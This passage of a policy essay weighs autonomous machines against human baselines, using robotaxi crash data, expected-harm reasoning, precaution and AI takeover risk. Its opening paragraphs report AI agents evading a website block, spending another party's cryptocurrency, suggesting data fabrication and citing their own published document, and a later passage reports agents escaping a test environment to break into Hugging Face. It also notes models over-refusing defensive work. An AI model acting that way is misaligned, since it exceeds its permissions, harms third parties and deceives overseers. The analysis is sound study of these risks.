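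OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by 16 October, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model paid for part of a test task with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not provided. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Whoever owned the wallet lost the money. An employee asked to approve the payment would have had an obvious chance to stop it.

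Autonomy has less to do with some of the other cases. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) describes a model that suggested ways to fabricate data it had failed to find. A chatbot that can't take any actions may do the same, and a person then decides whether to follow the advice. In another case, a model put a document online and cited it as a source for its own answer. Autonomy contributed in that case because the model could publish the document without asking anyone.

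The list does not show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI will include a case even if it harmed nobody and fits no pattern, and none of the first six had significant consequences. To calculate a rate, an outsider would also need to know how many tasks the agents had completed without trouble. The total also varies by source. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to 80 incidents.

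Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use rather than in tests. But the documents often give few details, and without more, nobody can tell whether having a person choose each step would have prevented the harm.

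### When autonomy prevents harm

The same test can also show that autonomy reduced the harm, because sometimes a person choosing every step would have made things worse. If a driver takes one second longer than a car's software to react to a child in the road, a car going 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres further before it starts to brake. Software that had to ask the driver for approval would lose this advantage.

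Robots can also go where people would get hurt. Mitchell and colleagues mention machines that defuse bombs, remove poisons or work in hazardous factories. Much of this benefit comes from sending a robot instead of a person, and an operator at a safe distance could often control its every move. Autonomy adds to the benefit when the radio link fails or the work is too fast for remote control.

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) see potential in surgical robots that operate less invasively than surgeons working alone, and in home-care robots that monitor an elderly person's vital signs. They would hold such robots to the medical principle of doing no harm, which they interpret as putting avoiding direct harm ahead of preventing harm. The principle would not permit killing one person to save five. On this view, the injuries a robot prevents do not simply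 cancel out the injuries it causes. They don't offer the principle as the only one a robot needs, and it could hardly be enough, because a robot that did nothing while its patient choked would satisfy it.

Machines that refuse dangerous orders are the clearest challenge to the restriction argument. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog at a pedestrian crossing. The light is green and its blind owner tells it to go, but a driver is about to run the red light. If the owner chose every step, they might well be killed.

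When the robot refuses the order, it makes a choice that no person has approved. A rule that required human approval for every choice would therefore forbid the robot to save its owner. Legislators could avoid this by restricting the actions a machine may start while leaving it free to stop or refuse.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing an instruction, and that people should be able to override some refusals if they accept liability for what follows. For example, a passenger could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. But no user could override a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders have not agreed to the risk.

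They are less consistent about danger to the user. They argue that the guide dog's owner should not be able to force it forward, but their summary of the rules lets users override refusals that protect only themselves. The difference matters to anyone designing the robot. An override respects the owner's right to take risks, but this owner cannot see the car and may not know the risk.

Refusals can also do harm when the machine misjudges the situation. During the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models. The models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face had to switch to an open-source model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

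## How to compare the machine with the people it replaces

Restricting a machine's autonomy may be a mistake even when that autonomy clearly adds to a harm, because the people who would otherwise do the work also cause harm. The right comparison is with the human baseline, the harm people cause when they do the same task under the same conditions. Driverless cars best show how to build such a baseline, because they have driven many miles in ordinary traffic and governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades.

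### Building a fair baseline

The simplest mistake is to compare accident totals without adjusting for miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), their crash rate per million miles is falling.

Differences in reporting can distort the comparison even more. People fail to report around half of all crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Until 2025, by contrast, companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

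Robotaxi companies report minor crashes that human drivers would not report to the police. To make the figures comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had reported 372 crashes in about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, or 7.4 per million miles. That is almost twice the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the researchers judged only 64 of Waymo's crashes reportable, which gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. These judgements were subjective, though the researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable.

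A fair comparison also requires similar roads. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the figures for human drivers. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures for each kind of street, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower roads.

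Finally, the machine has to be used enough for rare events to occur. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as people. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any mile, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a clean record falls to 5% after 275 million miles, so a fleet that drove that far without a death would show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them far sooner.

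### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes its own comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt. The human baseline was 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower.

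So for every 100 such crashes human drivers would have, the cars would have 18. A ban that gave those miles to average drivers would prevent 18 crashes but cause 100, a net increase of 82. Over the whole distance, the net increase would be 841 crashes.

Waymo took its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the areas where it operates. It then raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and weighted it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

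The second adjustment is harder to check by simple arithmetic. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who averaged over the whole urban area and made neither adjustment, got 1.27. Some weighting is fair, because crowded streets have more crashes, but the fivefold gap shows how much an analyst's choices can change the baseline.

Even so, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes across their four cities, almost the same as Waymo's figure. They also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes, which largely offsets their lower human baseline. Even a deliberately harsh comparison, between Waymo's own rate of 0.67 and their human rate of 1.49, puts the cars' rate 55% lower.

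Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the data that outsiders need to repeat the calculation. Its methods have also passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Even the independent researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can extend the finding to them.

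Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows that automatic braking works, because it compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. Waymo cites an insurance study carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

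Another objection is that many robotaxis have nobody inside to injure. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. This probably makes the injury figures look a little better, but crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and an airbag can go off in an empty car.

A more important limit is that the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That average is the right baseline for estimating what would happen if average drivers drove the same miles, but beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. It's also unclear that average drivers would replace robotaxis, since some passengers would hire a professional driver and others might drive home drunk. Waymo says there are no public figures for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

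The record is also too short to compare deaths reliably. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports at least one fatal crash involving a Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the robotaxi, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With numbers this small, one death more or less would greatly change the comparison.

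### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions.

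The DMV still called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into closed freeway work zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and by November they were driving into closures again.

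Waymo's 82% figure doesn't settle this because it covers only surface streets, and an average that included freeways wouldn't settle it either. Suppose the cars had 18 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have, and all 18 happened at roadworks. The cars would still have 82% fewer crashes than people, but keeping them away from roadworks could prevent all 18 without losing any of the benefit elsewhere. A good average is therefore a strong argument against banning the cars altogether, but a weak one against banning them from places where they keep failing.

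The lack of injuries isn't very reassuring, because injury statistics reflect a fault only after somebody gets hurt, and a car that enters a lane where people are working may hurt somebody the next time. The error also looks like a fault the cars share, because cars running the same software made the same mistake and the earlier repair had not fixed it. When one person drives into a closure, there is little reason to expect other drivers to do the same.

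The ban also carries a risk, because some passengers will travel instead with human drivers, who also crash on freeways and sometimes drive into roadworks by mistake. A full comparison would need Waymo's injury rate on freeways, but its cars have driven too few miles there to give a reliable one. Until better evidence exists, the DMV's decision seems reasonable, because the ban doesn't affect service on ordinary streets and ends once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

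### The cost of waiting

Restrictions that keep machines out of use until they are nearly perfect are harder to defend. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a model that its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt the cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future the researchers examined.

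The first part of the argument is that self-driving cars need wide use to improve, because they learn from miles on the road. Waymo's record is evidence against this. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year, yet they already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, at least on the streets where they operate. The second part, which still holds, is that once a machine is safer than the people it would replace, each year of delay allows injuries that the machine would have prevented.

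It is hard to know when a machine has reached that point. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock shows that nobody could confirm a 10% improvement in the death rate by test-driving a small fleet. A car that looks 10% safer might be worse, so a regulator has good reason to want a wider margin before approval. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that this did not influence the report.

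### Why people want machines to be much safer

Most people would set a high safety threshold for self-driving cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer. Other respondents answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. When the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, people were more willing to ride with the human than with an equally safe machine.

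Shariff and colleagues trace part of this demand to overconfidence. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highest demanded the most from the machine. That figure is close to the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, so the robotaxis may already be about as safe as the typical American believes their own driving to be.

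Most drivers can be right to rate themselves safer than the mean if a reckless minority causes much of the damage. The first survey also gave respondents no way to rate themselves below average. A second survey avoided both problems by asking people where they ranked among all drivers, and they still overrated themselves.

These surveys are a better guide to who will buy a ride than to what the law should allow. People who distrust robotaxis can take another taxi without any new rule. A ban would also stop people who accept the risk from riding in one, and it may make pedestrians less safe.

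### Good and bad reasons for a stricter standard

Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, thinks self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports. Sound reasons support this view, but each justifies a narrower demand than near-perfection.

Pedestrians don't choose to share the street with robotaxis or drunk drivers, but it is reasonable to object more strongly to a risk that someone else imposes for profit. That objection is a reason to count harm to bystanders separately, because a good average for passengers could hide an increase in harm to everyone else. Waymo's figures show no such increase, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

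Cars that run the same software can share the same faults. One driver with a bad habit endangers the people nearby, whereas a faulty update could affect all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars. The published average also pools several versions of the software, so it may be a poor guide to the newest. Regulators therefore have reason to keep checking after approval, and to ask that the cars be more than slightly safer than human drivers. How much safer they should be depends partly on rare disasters, which an average can easily miss.

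Some of the 18 crashes may not be among the original 100, and may injure people whom a human driver would have avoided. Those people have a serious complaint, especially if they belong to one group, such as road workers, whose risk has risen while everyone else's has fallen. A ban would also have victims, and in this case there would be more of them. They get less attention because nobody can identify the cyclist whom a robotaxi would have braked for. The possibility of new victims justifies examining who gets hurt, but it is a poor reason to accept more injuries overall.

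Other reasons are closer to bias. A machine is no more dangerous because people overrate their own driving. Preferring a human driver to a machine with the same safety record is hard to justify on safety grounds, though some people may doubt the machine's record. Vivid accidents can also sway people more than millions of uneventful miles. Teoh and colleagues recall that one crash was enough to shut down Uber's programme, after a test car killed a pedestrian, and another to shut down Cruise's, after a robotaxi dragged one. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, says people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is good advice for judging average safety, but a video can still reveal a fault that every car shares.

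### The pharmacy agent's routine errors

In the invented pharmacy case, the agent's routine errors harm 10 patients a year, while the pharmacists' harm 20. Counting only these errors, a ban would result in 10 more patients being harmed each year. A regulator who required the agent to be 90% safer than pharmacists would keep it banned until it harmed no more than two patients a year, and another 10 patients would be harmed for each year of waiting.

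A real pharmacy chain would have to work to get figures it could trust when comparing the agent with pharmacists. If pharmacists handled the requests the agent put on hold during a trial, they would get more of the difficult cases, and their error rate would look worse even if their work was just as good. The chain would have to count it against the agent when patients ran out of tablets while their requests were on hold. It would also need to look for pharmacists' mistakes as thoroughly as it searched the agent's log.

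A one-year trial might be too short to show which is safer. Suppose the agent and the pharmacists each handled 100,000 similar renewals, and the agent harmed 10 patients while the pharmacists harmed 20. If they were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in ten. A longer trial would help, and so would counting the errors that pharmacists caught before anyone was hurt, since there would be many more of them. But neither would reliably reveal a rare fault that could harm hundreds of patients at once, which could cancel out decades of preventing harm to 10 patients a year.

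## How to allow for rare and irreversible harm

Rare faults, which the comparison of routine errors leaves out, are probably the best reason to hesitate over a machine that looks safer than people. A limit seems the safer mistake. A regulator who wrongly forbids the invented pharmacy agent can permit it next year, but if the regulator permits it and a fault kills hundreds of patients, nobody can undo that harm.

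This argument is persuasive but slightly incomplete, because it leaves out the patients who die from a pharmacist's error while the agent is forbidden. Death and most serious injuries are irreversible whoever made the error, so irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer the pharmacists.

Whether people can still change course after a harm matters more than how severe it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates recoverable disasters, however severe, from three outcomes that civilisation can't recover from: extinction, irreversible collapse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If a pharmacy chain's AI agent made a fault that harmed thousands, that would be dreadful, but the chain could switch the agent off the next morning. Irreversibility is a much stronger argument for restricting a machine that could stop people from ever switching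 it off.

### A one per cent chance of a common fault

Suppose the pharmacy agent has a 1% chance each year of developing a common fault that harms 2,000 patients before anyone finds it. Expected harm is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability, so the fault adds 20 patients a year (1% of 2,000) to the 10 whom the agent's routine errors harm. The total of 30 is worse than the pharmacists' 20. The agent and the pharmacists would have equal expected harm if the yearly chance of the fault were 0.5%, because the fault would then add 10 patients a year.

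The verdict therefore depends on whether the yearly chance of the fault is above or below 0.5%, and nobody can find that out by watching the agent work. The agent would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the fault if the yearly chance were 1%, and a 95% chance if it were 0.5%, so ten clean years would hardly help a regulator tell the two apart. Meanwhile, the agent would look excellent, with 100 patients harmed instead of 200. It would take about 600 clean years to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 0.5%, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. Six hundred pharmacy chains could collect those years of evidence in one year, but if they all ran the same software, they might all have the same fault, and the evidence would be much weaker.

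The chain could also search for faults directly, for example by giving the agent thousands of prescriptions with odd abbreviations. That would probably lower the risk, but it would mostly reveal the kinds of fault somebody had thought to look for.

Pharmacists may share faults too. A misprint in a dosing guide could mislead everyone in the chain who relied on it. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a common fault in the agent and *b* the chance of one among the pharmacists, and suppose that either would harm 2,000 patients. Expected harm is equal when 10 + 2,000*a* = 20 + 2,000*b*, or when *a* is half a percentage point higher than *b*. If the pharmacists' chance were 0.5%, an agent with a 1% chance would cause the same expected harm.

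A fault among pharmacists might well harm fewer people, because one of them could notice a strange dose and call the others. The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the agent's expected harm would equal that of pharmacists with no shared faults if someone caught its fault after 1,000 patients instead of 2,000, so a limit that slows the damage could change the conclusion.

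### Precaution, worst cases and open options

Regulators who can't estimate the probability of a harm sometimes turn to precautionary rules, which seem not to require an estimate. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes two influential versions of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, from a meeting of environmentalists, goes further by placing the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

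The Rio version fits well with comparing expected harm, which also counts unproven harms. Under it, the pharmacy chain couldn't refuse a cheap safeguard merely because the fault was hypothetical. The Wingspread version can give a different answer, because the chain would first have to prove the agent safe. A regulator comparing expected harm would permit the agent if they thought the chance of a fault was probably about 0.1%, but if proof of safety required 600 years without a fault, the Wingspread version would in effect ban it.

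An even stricter rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to choose the second. But if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million and the slap were almost certain, the first might be better, and maximin would still rule it out.

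The same happens in the pharmacy example. If the pharmacists share no faults, the agent's worst possible year is far worse than theirs. Maximin therefore forbids the agent even if the chance of a fault is one in a million, whereas comparing expected harm permits it whenever that chance is below 0.5%.

The political philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special circumstances. As Sunstein explains, the chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and must find the worst outcome of the alternatives almost impossible to accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible. The pharmacy case fails the second condition because the agent's routine work would spare 10 patients a year, and a regulator can't treat that gain as minor. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general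 but accepts it under some conditions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

A more practical approach is to ask whether the answer would be the same across a plausible range. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis and recommends it when analysts can put bounds on what they don't know. If they were confident that the agent's chance of a fault was between 0.1% and 0.4%, the agent would be the better choice throughout that range. If the range were 0.6% to 3%, the pharmacists would be the better choice. A range of 0.1% to 2% would include values that favor each, so it wouldn't settle the choice.

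Keeping options open is valuable for a different reason: people may soon know more. Suppose the fault chance is equally likely to be zero or 0.8%, and that a year's study of the software will reveal which, whether or not the agent is in use. The average chance is 0.4%, so the agent's expected harm in the first year is 18 patients, slightly better than the pharmacists' 20. Over ten years, four plans would lead to these expected numbers of harmed patients:

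| Plan | If the chance is zero | If the chance is 0.8% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pharmacists throughout | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Commit to the agent for ten years | 100 | 260 | 180 |
| Keep the pharmacists for a year, then choose | 110 | 200 | 155 |
| Use the agent for a year, then choose | 100 | 206 | 153 |

If the regulator had to make a permanent choice today, the agent would be the better option, at 180 against 200. Waiting a year is better than either permanent choice, so a regulator may have good reason to hold back a machine that already looks slightly safer than people. But using the agent during that year is better still, provided the chain can go back, which it can't do if it has dismissed its pharmacists. Keeping options open is a reason to avoid commitments that are hard to undo, and it favours restriction only when permission would be harder to reverse than restriction.

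### How uncertain the estimates are for advanced AI

With the most advanced AI, the possible disaster is far larger and estimates of its probability differ far more. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano says the chance that AI systems take over is perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking personally. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports another estimate from inside the industry.

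Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, named after the slang for the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, describes many catastrophe scenarios as speculative at best. It finds no clear evidence that commercially released models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned, meaning that they act against what their developers or users intend. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but experts have no record of past takeovers from which to calculate the probability of one. Even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are probably a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

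Assessments of particular models give a regulator more evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

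METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A model's limited capability is only a temporary reason for confidence, because models improve. METR (2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because that model could do so little. By November 2026 this reason looked weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company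 believes, in which case the main reason for calling the risk low would be wrong.

Calling a risk "low" also doesn't give a regulator a probability to multiply by the number of possible victims. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. If so, breakeven analysis is of little use, because it needs those bounds.

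### Ruling out the most dangerous machines

Some researchers, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) in *How to not build AGI*, conclude that nobody should build the machines most likely to cause an irreversible disaster, and that other AI can continue under ordinary rules. Aguirre opposes building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality (competence across most kinds of work) and high intelligence. Current systems can have one of these properties without the others; a robotaxi is highly autonomous but can only drive, while a simple chatbot can discuss almost anything but acts only when asked. A machine with all three could form plans in any field and carry them out, and Aguirre expects it to take power from its makers instead of giving them more. If so, people who regretted building it might be unable to undo the decision.

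Aguirre would have governments prohibit some AI development, chiefly a runaway advance to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and manage today's powerful general systems without banning them. Aguirre would enforce these limits through the specialised chips that such AI needs, which are expensive and very difficult to make. Manufacturers could build chips that work only in approved locations, connect only to approved chips, or stop unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence. The licence would partly solve Wiener's problem with off switches, because the machine would stop if nobody did anything. Renewing every licence automatically would remove that protection.

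The plan depends on powerful AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing, and on agreement between countries, since developers could avoid a local ban by moving. Aguirre wants prohibited AI to be defined as crisply as possible, but this is hard because all three properties come in degrees, and today's coding agents already have a good deal of each. The pharmacy agent would probably fall outside the prohibition because it does only one job, yet its common fault could harm 2,000 people. The prohibition is aimed at disasters that humanity can't recover from, so other rules would have to cover smaller ones.

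The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI that is intelligent but does not act on its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that develops theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. It could help researchers, or guard against harm from another AI system by estimating the risk of each action that system proposes and blocking those that are too risky. In a pharmacy, it might estimate the danger of each renewal and leave the pharmacist to send out the medicine.

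This would remove some of the ways autonomy adds to harm, because the system couldn't spend money or break into a server on its own. It wouldn't remove shared faults, since one wrong estimate could mislead every pharmacist who trusted it. It might also be easy to undo, because a company in a hurry could turn the system back into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out whatever it recommends. Bengio's proposal therefore still needs a rule about what people may connect such a system to, and somebody to enforce it.

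### Objections to precaution

Sunstein argues that strong precaution gives no guidance because it forbids every choice, including doing nothing. By the same standard, a regulator who bans the pharmacy agent because nobody has proved it safe should also ban the pharmacists, who harm 20 patients a year. Sunstein suggests that people overlook this partly because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Scholars once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for avoiding the worst outcome, but Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

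The objection succeeds against any rule that counts only the new machine's harms. It is weaker against a narrower rule that would demand extra care where a mistake could leave people unable to correct it, and would also count what people lose by taking that care. Sunstein accepts something similar. He finds maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, more attractive the worse the worst case is and the less people lose by avoiding it. Avoiding the worst case with advanced AI might mean losing a great deal, including large gains in health and safety. A pause would only delay most of those gains, but people who died during it would never receive them.

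Another objection is that even a tiny probability can justify a ban if the imagined disaster is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is more than most bans could plausibly cause. By that reasoning, a regulator could forbid almost any invention that someone can imagine causing a catastrophe.

But there is usually an equally unsupported story on the other side, such as the chance that the forbidden machine would have stopped a pandemic that killed everyone. Without evidence for either, there is little reason to let one decide the matter. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for separate evidence at each step, from the first failure, through its spread, to the failure of every attempt at recovery. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for some early steps, because agents worked together without permission and got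 out of their test environment. Christiano thinks it went almost as a takeover attempt would, but without the ambition to take over. The break-in is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to recover. The objection also doesn't apply to anyone who believes the 10% or 50% estimates, because those aren't tiny. The dispute there is over whether the estimates are any good.

Critics may also doubt that a temporary limit will be temporary. Officials who lift a ban risk blame for the next accident, but they are rarely blamed for harm to patients that the banned machine would have prevented. People whose jobs the limit protects also have a reason to defend it. But permission can be just as hard to withdraw once a company has invested in the machine and dismissed the staff it replaced. Limits can also end too early, as Waymo's return to freeways in July 2026 suggests.

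A regulator can reduce both dangers by stating in advance what evidence would end the limit, and by setting an expiry date so that keeping the limit requires a fresh decision. The regulator also has to let somebody collect the evidence. If the pharmacy agent stays banned until its chance of a fault is known, and the ban covers trials and access to the software for testing, the regulator may never get the evidence needed to end the ban.

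## Who answers for the harm, and which decisions people should keep

Some people would restrict a machine even if they were certain it harmed fewer people than the staff it replaced. Their reason is either that nobody may be fairly to blame for what the machine does, or that people should make certain decisions themselves, above all the decision to kill. Philosophers have developed both reasons most fully for weapons, and governments argued over both at the United Nations in 2026.

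### Matthias on machines that learn

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame because nobody controlled or could foresee the machine's choice. The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that go on learning while people use them. Its argument has four steps:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act otherwise.
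2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Therefore, nobody is fairly responsible for some of what it does.

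If a candle burns down a house while its owner is using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility is harder to assign for an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower to cut waiting times. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The elevator also learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works, not a defect.

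Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If an expert confirmed each diagnosis, patients would have somebody to hold responsible, but the program exists because there is no expert. Human approval, a rule that a person must accept each action before the machine carries it out, may therefore be unavailable where a machine is most useful.

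The argument is weak where it moves from the third step to the fourth. Nobody could predict that the elevator would strand this executive on this day, but its manufacturer knew that it would sometimes strand somebody and sold it anyway. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the danger, but calls this a different point, when it looks more like the main one. The invented pharmacy chain is in the same position. It can't tell which renewals its agent will get wrong, but it expects some of the errors to harm patients, so it chooses that risk if it goes ahead.

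The argument is stronger for harms that nobody had reason to expect, but those are probably rarer than they seem. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but there are still people to criticise, because the company had left off protections it uses in its public products.

The 2004 article does not call for restriction. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so society will have to face the responsibility gap.

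### Sparrow on weapons

Three years later, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar gap in responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons. He added the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He argued that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason for the premise, since a court can't punish a war crime if there is nobody to put on trial.

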